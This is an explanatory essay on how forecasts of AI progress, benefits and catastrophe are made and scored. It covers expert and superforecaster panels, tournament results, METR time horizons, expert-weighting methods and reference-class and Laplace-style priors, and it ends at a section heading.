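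The 10% figure is likely to be quoted as the experts' probability of catastrophe, although it assumes a scenario that most of them think unlikely. In a separate study described below, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance on average, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Suppose someone with those probabilities puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% after slow progress, 5% after moderate progress and 10% after rapid progress. Their overall probability is 0.39 × 2 + 0.47 × 5 + 0.14 × 10, or about 4.5%. (The 5% is an assumption, because the institute's summary gives medians only for the slow and rapid scenarios.)

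The difference between 2% and 10% also reflects more than the effect of more capable AI. A world with rapid progress by 2030 would probably differ in other ways, such as how fiercely companies and governments were competing. The institute therefore says its scenarios only partially identify the added risk.

The experts' median probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15% after rapid progress. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent. The median share was 67% after rapid progress and about 30% after slow progress. If AI's 2% after slow progress is 30% of the total, the total is just under 7%. That would leave about 5% for other causes in both scenarios, so the experts seem to treat AI mostly as an addition to other dangers. This calculation is rough because it treats medians as if they were one person's answers. Some respondents objected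 that AI is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine.

The institute's summary of Wave 9 gives no superforecaster medians for catastrophe, so it isn't clear whether superforecasters and experts have moved closer together on it. The two groups are now close on several related questions. For example, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. These forecasts and the halved gap on AI's overall impact suggest that any remaining disagreement is about the most extreme outcomes.

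The missing medians are a reason to publish full tables alongside every summary. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, has already complained about the institute's summary of Wave 5. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the full report gave a very different account of whether AI systems would soon beat top human forecasters. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in that question, and readers need the full report to check its complaint.

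The LEAP experts' figures for 2050 and 2100 after slow progress are close to those the superforecasters gave in 2022, and their figures after rapid progress are close to the specialists'. The adversarial collaboration is evidence that the two groups disagreed in 2022 about more than the speed of AI progress, because its two sides largely agreed on how capable AI would be by 2100 and still disagreed about existential catastrophe.

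### An order that came too late to count

Wave 9 also asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic had already released both models, so the directive did not restrict an initial release, and the Forecasting Research Institute ruled that it did not meet the criterion.

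The ruling follows the question's wording, but that wording greatly affects the scores. Suppose a forecaster gave a 25% chance of a restriction by 2028. If the question had covered withdrawals as well as first releases, the directive would have settled it as "yes", and the forecaster's Brier score would be (0.25 − 1)², or 0.56. If no order meets the actual criterion by 2028, the score will be 0.25², or 0.06. A forecaster who gave 75% would have the same two scores the other way round. Someone who predicted that a government would soon cut off access to a leading model for safety reasons was arguably right about what happened, but could still get the worse score.

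The written reasons show what each forecaster expected. Those who expected a late restriction argued that governments usually regulate how a product is deployed and used, and seldom stop its publication beforehand. The June directive fits that argument well, even though many people would have called such a dramatic intervention early. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back a Mythos model, which they saw as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Auditors who read these reasons can give both sides some credit, which they couldn't do from a score alone.

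The institute is watching later releases, including GPT-5.6, for an action that meets the criterion. If a government asks a company to delay a model and the company agrees, the institute will have to decide whether that counts as the government restricting the release. Publishing rulings on such cases before they arise would help.

### Health, wealth and life satisfaction

In Wave 10, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, panelists answered questions about benefits, again assuming slow or rapid progress by 2030. The table gives the experts' median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

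| Outcome | Recent level | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Yearly growth in advanced economies, 2050 | about 2% | not stated | 5% |
| Yearly growth in emerging and developing economies, 2050 | 4.4% | not stated | about 6% |

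Average life satisfaction worldwide is now 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10. Most groups of forecasters expected it to rise only to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, whatever the pace of progress. They pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had changed it much. Many also doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be a major reason for fewer deaths from disease in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high. Several thought AI might help more by reducing poverty.

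US life expectancy rose by about 13 years in the 77 years from 1946 to 2023. The experts expect it to rise by 16 years over the next 77 if AI progress is rapid, and by only 6 if it is slow. So even if AI can outdo the best human researchers by 2030, they expect life expectancy to rise only about a fifth faster than it did after the Second World War. Their caution may be justified, since ageing could be very hard to slow. But they may also have stayed close to the past because the panel shows them historical figures with its questions, a practice meant to make forecasts more realistic.

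Within the panel, benefit forecasts get much the same scrutiny as risk forecasts, because the same people make both, assume the same scenarios and write down their reasons. The main difference is that panellists give the probability of an extreme event for catastrophe, while most of the benefit figures are typical outcomes. Someone can give a 10% chance of a catastrophe and name 95 years as the median life expectancy without contradiction, because the median depends little on what happens in the worst tenth of cases.

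The growth question allows a fairer comparison because the experts also said how high growth might go. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 10% chance that growth in advanced economies would be at least 10% in 2050, and a 5% chance that AI would have caused a catastrophe by then. It would help to ask more questions of this kind, such as how likely life expectancy is to pass 110.

Outside the panel, the benefit forecasts have been tested less than the extinction forecasts. The forecast of 95 years comes from a single survey, without the paid debates and test of wording used for the institute's extinction estimates. A similar debate between AI researchers and, for example, biologists who study ageing would probably improve that forecast.

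Forecasts of benefit are much easier to audit, however. If deaths from the three diseases fall by a constant percentage each year, they should reach about 2.1 million in 2035 on the slow path and 1.2 million on the rapid one. Public health statistics could distinguish these paths within ten years, whereas a decade without extinction is almost no evidence about P(doom). But the fall may not be steady, and the benefits of rapid progress could come late. Also, at most one of the panel's scenarios will come true, so nobody can score the forecasts conditional on the others.

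### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about its effects

A single median doesn't show how unsure each person is or how much people differ. On questions about quantities, LEAP asks for a low, a middle and a high figure, so the institute can separate the two. Suppose one person expects AI to assist with 10% of working hours, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another expects 30%, with a standard deviation of 10. The variance from individual uncertainty is the average of 5² and 10², or 62.5. The variance from disagreement is the variance of 10 and 30, or 100. Uncertainty therefore accounts for 38% of the total variance of 162.5, and disagreement for 62%.

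In the panel's first three waves, 49% of the variance in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from differences between experts. About half of the variance would therefore remain even if all the experts agreed on their central forecasts. Among the public, individual uncertainty accounted for only 37% of the variance.

This method is unsuitable for P(doom). For an event that either happens or does not, the variance within one person's forecast is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability they give. If one person gives extinction a 0.4% chance and another gives it 3%, about 99% of the total variance is within the individual forecasts, even though one estimate is more than seven times the other. Ratios are a better measure of disagreement about rare events.

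In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to find out what people disagree about. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, far longer than a LEAP wave. Respondents forecast the US economy overall and under the same three scenarios.

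The economists expected growth of 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, or 3.5% if AI progress by 2030 was rapid. In the rapid scenario, the superforecasters expected 4% and the AI experts 5.3%. No group's median was close to the 30% a year that some writers on AI have discussed. If progress was rapid, the economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with roughly half of the fall due to AI.

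The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variance in the economists' forecasts into four parts:

| Source of variance | Growth, late 2020s | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% | 56.7% |
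| Disagreement about the outcome at a given pace | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the pace | 0.3% | 0.2% |

On growth, disagreement about AI's effects accounted for about 50 times as much variance as disagreement about its progress. Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham was wrong but mention a weakness in their test. Two economists who both assume "rapid" progress may imagine different AI systems, for example with more or less capable robots. The calculation then counts their disagreement about AI progress as disagreement about its economic effects.

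The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast. It therefore leaves out disagreement over whether progress will be slow or moderate, which was considerable. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differed by only 0.6 percentage points, so counting this disagreement would add roughly 2% of the total variance. That is still far below 16%, so the conclusion does not change.

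The results also warrant caution. The researchers could not use between 11% and 21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, because the overall forecast was inconsistent with the forecast for rapid progress. Usually the economist had given rapid progress a substantial chance and a very wide range of outcomes, but had given a narrow range overall. The researchers had already asked people to correct simpler inconsistencies, so even paid experts with hours to work find it hard to keep conditional forecasts coherent. The sample may also have contained few people with extreme views about AI, and Karger and colleagues accept that their scenarios may not capture what the most optimistic people in the industry expect.

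The pace of progress seems to matter more for catastrophe than for growth, since the LEAP experts' median probability of catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high after rapid progress as after slow progress. Two people who accepted both figures could differ by at most a factor of five, even if one was certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress. The final medians of the two sides in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of more than 160. Those two sides were judging a more extreme outcome, so the comparison is loose, but most of that gap must come from different views of what highly capable AI would do.

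## How past AI forecasts have scored

Nobody can score forecasts about 2100 yet, but many other predictions about AI have already come true or failed. In the one large study of this question, the forecasters who did best on those predictions did not agree with each other about extinction. If they had agreed, that would have been a reason to prefer their view.

### The tournament's first 38 results

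By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. On four of the AI questions, progress was faster than most participants had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
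|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results favour the experts' view of AI progress, but how strongly depends on whether they count as four surprises or one. If the results were independent, multiplying the four ratios between the groups' probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in AI models, and counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

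The experts did worse than the superforecasters on two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but they were closer to the truth only in AI.

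Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations above the least accurate, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants nevertheless did no better than two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Their success does not make them reliable for P(doom), because the no-change rule would put the chance of extinction at 0% every year until it happened.

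The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend. Taking the median can't remove an error that most people share, so if nearly everyone in a group expects too little from AI, the median will also be too low.

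### What a correlation near zero can show

The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so these track records give no basis for choosing between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the specialists' 3%.

A real relationship could still exist. Even if all 169 participants had answered every question, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of zero would run from about −0.15 to +0.15. The accuracy scores also partly reflect luck, which pulls any correlation towards zero. If only a quarter of the variance in scores reflected lasting skill, the observed correlation would be half the true one (the square root of a quarter), so a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15.

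Luck affects the scores a lot because the questions overlap. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of 0.2, 38 questions carry as much information as about 4.5 independent ones (38 / (1 + 37 × 0.2)). If language models had stalled in 2023 and green hydrogen had become cheap, many participants' scores would have changed together, and the ranking might look quite different.

The participants were also a select group who varied less in skill than the population, which makes a relationship between accuracy and risk estimates harder to detect. The institute's measure also covers every subject. Accuracy on AI questions alone might well correlate with higher estimates of AI risk, because the specialists gave higher probabilities both to the AI results and to extinction. Such a correlation would be better evidence about who understands AI progress than about who understands its dangers.

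The null result does count against a strong relationship between worry and forecasting accuracy. If the least worried participants had been much better or much worse forecasters than the most worried, even noisy scores should have shown some sign of it.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

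### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Most found the survey through social media or an AI newsletter, and 73% said they had some experience in the field. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced results from its o3 model that changed three of the starting values, though the one for RE-Bench changed very little.

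| Measure | At the time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
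| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, though their accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. The median forecast among people who answered before o3 was about 30% too low, and the median forecast among those who answered afterwards was about 10% too high.

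The largest miss was on revenue, which grew about 4.8-fold. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but many respondents also seem to have assumed that revenue would only double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion.

Forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise the official risk levels of its models. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of those medians is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

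Some respondents gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The share that contained it varied from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-Bench, and averaged 77% over the seven measures. An average so close to 80% suggests good calibration, but everyone forecast the same seven results, so one more surprise as large as the one for revenue would have lowered the average noticeably.

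As in the tournament, people's broader views had little to do with their accuracy. Those who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 had a mean score (higher is better) of −0.014 for their benchmark forecasts, and those who expected it later had a mean of +0.059. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and the difference in means was not statistically significant. Epoch suggests that people can agree about the next benchmark score while disagreeing about whether benchmarks measure progress towards such machines.

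### A scenario graded by its authors

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026), which two of the scenario's authors published in February 2026, compares the scenario's first year with actual events. It expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario. The overall pace was about 0.65, at which a development that the scenario placed a year ahead would take about 18 months.

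The scenario predicted that SWE-Bench scores would reach 85% by mid-2025, but they had risen only from 72% to 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. Most of the descriptive predictions were correct, including that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations and unreliable in practice.

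The overall grade depends heavily on how the forecasters calculated it. They averaged over categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average of the 15 gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84. The length of programming tasks that AI could do grew at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory typical of their model. It grew at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory they originally published, which contained an error but which a stricter auditor would use.

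In July Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 0.75, and in August the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, put it at 0.7 to 0.9. The group had new data, but it had also removed some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slow. Its biggest error was expecting the public to pay much more attention to AI. It had also expected China to consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, but saw no sign of this.

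*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that by November AI was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario in one important respect, how much it was speeding up AI progress. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. The update takes this to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of the team's August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. The estimate also covers only one company, so it doesn't show that the earlier grades were wrong.

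The scenario describes one course of events and gives no probability for each step, so nobody can check its calibration or give it a Brier score. Its grade measures how fast events are moving along that course. A scenario could score well on pace until 2027 and still be wrong about superintelligence.

### How long a task AI can do

METR's time horizon, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is one of the most closely watched measures of AI progress. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve to a model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 80%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works.

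When the LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how long the longest horizon would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes below the experts'.

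The experts' forecast implies that the horizon would double about every seven months, close to its average pace since 2019. In early April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, a horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to between 5.5 and 6.4 hours by the end of the year. Todd (2026), a panel member who had forecast about 6 hours, judged in October that that figure was on track, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

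Forecasters who follow the measure closely have also been too cautious. In January 2026 the record 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, was about 5 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. Less than two months later a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. However, the 12-hour estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests include few tasks that long.

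Measurement uncertainty also affects the scoring. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however it was calculated, but that the horizons were 28% to 47% longer once failed human attempts were taken into account. That would raise May's figure from 3.1 hours to between 4.0 and 4.6, above all three of the panel's medians for December. This wouldn't change anyone's score, because the panel was forecasting METR's published figure, but it does make a forecast in hours partly a forecast of METR's methods. A forecast of the doubling time would better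 test people's understanding of AI.

### Which way the errors ran

Most errors in forecasting what AI can do have been underestimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a test from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and superforecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks such as MATH. In Todd's scorecard for the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the score was 94% by September. AI researchers were even less accurate on mathematics, with a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a Millennium Prize-type problem.

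Revenue forecasts have usually been too low as well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies may turn out too high, though.

Most of the overestimates were about how people and institutions would respond to AI. Forecasters expected more public concern than there was, and *AI 2027* predicted a larger reaction from China. SWE-Bench is an exception among the technical forecasts, because both the survey and the scenario predicted higher scores than models achieved. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now.

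Faster progress than expected is a reason to raise estimates of catastrophe, but only to the extent that they depend on the speed of progress. The hypothetical LEAP respondent who gave rapid progress a 14% chance had an overall probability of catastrophe of about 4.5%. If this person now gives slow progress 10%, moderate progress 40% and rapid progress 50%, and keeps the same estimate for each scenario, the overall probability rises to 7.2%. That increase is substantial but small compared with the 160-fold gap between the two sides of the adversarial collaboration.

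Overestimating how people respond may matter as much. Three of the concerned participants in that study lowered their estimates because policymakers and the public seemed to be reacting to AI. If forecasters tend to expect too much reaction, these three may have lowered theirs too much.

### Forecasts scored after 25 years

All these records cover three years or less. Longer records are rare, and Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old forecasts are too vaguely worded to score. But the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected long-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997 and scored them in 2022. Participants estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that particular borders would change.

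*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) found that specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons, with average Brier scores of 0.034 and 0.057 (lower is better). Specialists had no advantage on borders, where they scored 0.097 and generalists scored 0.092. Accuracy declined on both subjects as forecasts extended further into the future, but the error grew 2.5 times as fast for borders.

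A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measures how well forecasters distinguished countries that went nuclear from those that did not. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen country that went nuclear had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that did not, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Specialists scored 0.98 on five-year forecasts and 0.97 on 25-year forecasts, while generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On questions about borders, both groups fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

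The specialists were ahead on nuclear weapons at five years and further ahead at 25, but they had no lead on borders at either range. This is the best evidence that short-range accuracy can carry over to long-range questions. Tetlock and his co-authors accept a suggestion by the political scientist Daniel Treisman that expertise helps when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone sees them. A country needs both the means to build a bomb and a reason to want one, and specialists had decades of cases to learn from, whereas borders change for many different local reasons.

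The evidence is thin, though. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries on the list acquired nuclear weapons. Specialists had given Iran a 52% chance on average, and according to the follow-up, their lead would have vanished if Iran had built a bomb and prompted others in the region to do the same. Participants also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. On that scale, a 0.4% chance of extinction through AI and a 3% chance would both round to zero.

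AI specialists have results from questions about benchmarks, but those differ in kind from questions about extinction. They have no earlier cases of extinction to learn from, and no five-year results on the extinction question itself.

### Weighting experts by their scores

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for turning test scores into weights, and set it out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). In Cooke's classical model, experts first answer test questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For each quantity an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one that it has a 50% chance of falling below, and one that it has a 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. Here is where the truth fell for two hypothetical experts on ten questions:

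| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if well calibrated | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Expert B is overconfident, since the truth fell outside B's outer values six times out of ten. Cooke's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which is about 0.83 for A and 0.0018 for B. Each expert's weight is proportional to this score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. If B's information score is twice A's, the weights are in the ratio 0.83 to 0.0036, so A gets 99.6% of the total. Organisers can also give no weight to experts whose accuracy score is below a set minimum.

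Suppose A gives extinction a 3% chance and B gives it 0.4%. The weighted average is 2.99%, while a plain average would be 1.7%. But if two of the six results outside B's values had fallen inside them, one at each end, B's accuracy score would have been about 0.10, or 56 times as high. Questions on AI benchmarks overlap so much that a single surprise can easily move two results.

The tournament found no correlation between accuracy and views on extinction, which makes Cooke's method hard to justify for P(doom). Weighting changes an average only if the people with more weight tend to give higher or lower estimates than the rest, so without such a correlation, weighting by accuracy should leave the average roughly unchanged. In practice the average could still move a long way, because Cooke's weights often give one or two people nearly all the influence. In the adversarial collaboration, final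 individual estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe ranged from 0.0001% to 55%, so the pooled figure would depend mostly on who happened to do best on the test.

The method is more likely to work on questions about AI that resolve within a few years, such as next year's time horizon or company revenues. For these, organisers can use test questions of the same kind as the target question and check whether the weighted forecast beats the plain median. In the tournament, the plain median was already about one standard deviation better than a typical participant.

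## Base rates, reference classes and chains of steps

Cooke's weights apply to estimates that people have already given. Forecasters can also derive a number by counting how often similar things have happened, or by splitting the event into steps, estimating the probability of each and multiplying. An auditor can then check the derivation as well as the forecaster's record. Both methods still need judgement to choose the cases or list the steps. For AI, these methods have produced probabilities from below 0.01% to above 75%.

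### Counting similar cases

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman sat on a committee writing a school textbook in Israel. The members expected to finish in about two years, but it took them eight. After they made that estimate, Kahneman asked a colleague on the committee how similar groups had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken at least seven years.

The colleague drew the answer from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. The base rate is the share of those cases with a given outcome, such as the 40% of committees that gave up. A forecaster starts from that rate and adjusts it for whatever makes the present case unusual.

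Every case belongs to many classes. A 60-year-old may be a smoker, a marathon runner and the child of long-lived parents. Each of those groups has a different death rate, and the group of people who are all three may be too small to have a useful one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that it arises for people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief as well as for those who treat them as frequencies. If any coherent degrees of belief are acceptable, the theory doesn't help anyone choose a number. If reasonable degrees of belief must also fit known frequencies, someone still has to decide which frequencies to use. Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. The 60-year-old has one probability of death given that they smoke and another given that they run marathons, and there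 may be no single correct probability apart from these.

For AI, the choice of class makes an enormous difference:

| Reference class | Record | Rate it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal species in ordinary times | A typical species lasts about a million years | 0.007% chance of extinction by 2100 |
| Large land mammals as humans spread | About two-thirds of genera died out | 65% chance of extinction, with no deadline |
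| Major new technologies | None of about 24 killed a tenth of humanity within five years | About 4% chance that the next one does |
| Lasting accelerations of economic growth | Two in about 12,000 years (farming and industry) | 1.2% chance of another by 2100 |
| Predictions of the end of the world | None came true | Close to 0% |

More careful counting cannot settle which row is right. The two rows on mammals differ by a factor of about 9,000 because one applies if AI is like any other feature of the environment and the other applies if it is like a more capable species. The sceptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration already disagreed about which of these AI resembles.

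The other rows also have problems. The 4% for new technologies depends on the five-year limit in the definition of catastrophe. That limit excludes ocean-going sailing ships, which carried European diseases to the Americas and by one estimate led to the deaths of about a tenth of humanity over the following century. Counting that case would raise the chance for the next technology to nearly 8%. Past predictions of doom are weaker evidence than they look, because only survivors can compile the list (an effect called the anthropic shadow).

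Forecasts of great benefit depend just as much on how the base rate is calculated. Economic growth has accelerated twice in 12,000 years, with farming and then with industry, which makes a third acceleration this century unlikely. But the economist Robin Hanson measures time in doublings of the world economy instead of years. He estimates that the farming economy doubled fewer than ten times before industry took over, and that the industrial economy has now doubled about as often, so by his measure another acceleration is roughly due. Two past accelerations give little basis for choosing between these measures. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that there is no usable reference class for extinction by AI.

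### Laplace's rule and Davidson's alternative

When an event has never happened, its observed frequency is zero, but few people would call it impossible on that account. In the 18th century Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a rule for such cases. After s successes in n trials, the chance of success on the next trial is (s + 1) / (n + 2). The rule follows from treating every possible success rate as equally likely before the first trial. (The 4% for new technologies above comes from it: no catastrophes in 24 trials gives 1/26.)

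If an event has not happened in n years, the rule puts the chance that it happens at least once in the next m years at m / (n + m + 1). For human extinction in the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100, everything depends on when the count begins:

| Start of the count | Years survived | Chance of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| The first *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 0.02% |
| The first nuclear weapons | 81 | 47% |
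| The release of ChatGPT | 4 | 94% |

The last figure is absurd because, before any trials, the rule puts the chance of success in the first year at 1/2. That may be fair for an unfamiliar coin, but nobody should start by giving extinction even odds every time a new danger appears.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, removed this assumption in *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), which estimates when AGI will arrive. Davidson lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial. If that chance is 1/N, the chance on the next trial after n failures is 1 / (N + n). Laplace's rule is the case in which N is 2. Davidson started the count in 1956, when AI research became a field, and considered first-year chances from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable, with 1/300 as the central value. He based this range on reference classes such as ambitious technologies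 that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and famous mathematical conjectures.

By 2020 the field had 64 years without AGI behind it. The chance of AGI in the following 16 years, by 2036, is 16 / (N + 79):

- Laplace's rule, with N = 2, gives 20%.
- A first-year chance of 1/100 gives 9%.
- A first-year chance of 1/300 gives 4%.
- A first-year chance of 1/1,000 gives 1.5%.

Davidson's own central figure was higher, about 8%, because he also tried counting trials by research effort and computing power. Both were growing quickly, so 16 more years would contain far more trials than he would get by counting calendar years.

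Davidson called these priors "semi-informative" because they leave out most of what anyone knows about AI, including how well the systems work. Forecasters can start from them and then consider that evidence. They still face the reference class problem, because they must choose a class to set N and decide what counts as a trial, but a wrong choice changes the answer less. Over the whole range he considered reasonable, the answer changes by a factor of six, while the starting date alone changed Laplace's answer for extinction by a factor of nearly 4,000.

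### The Millennium Prize forecast

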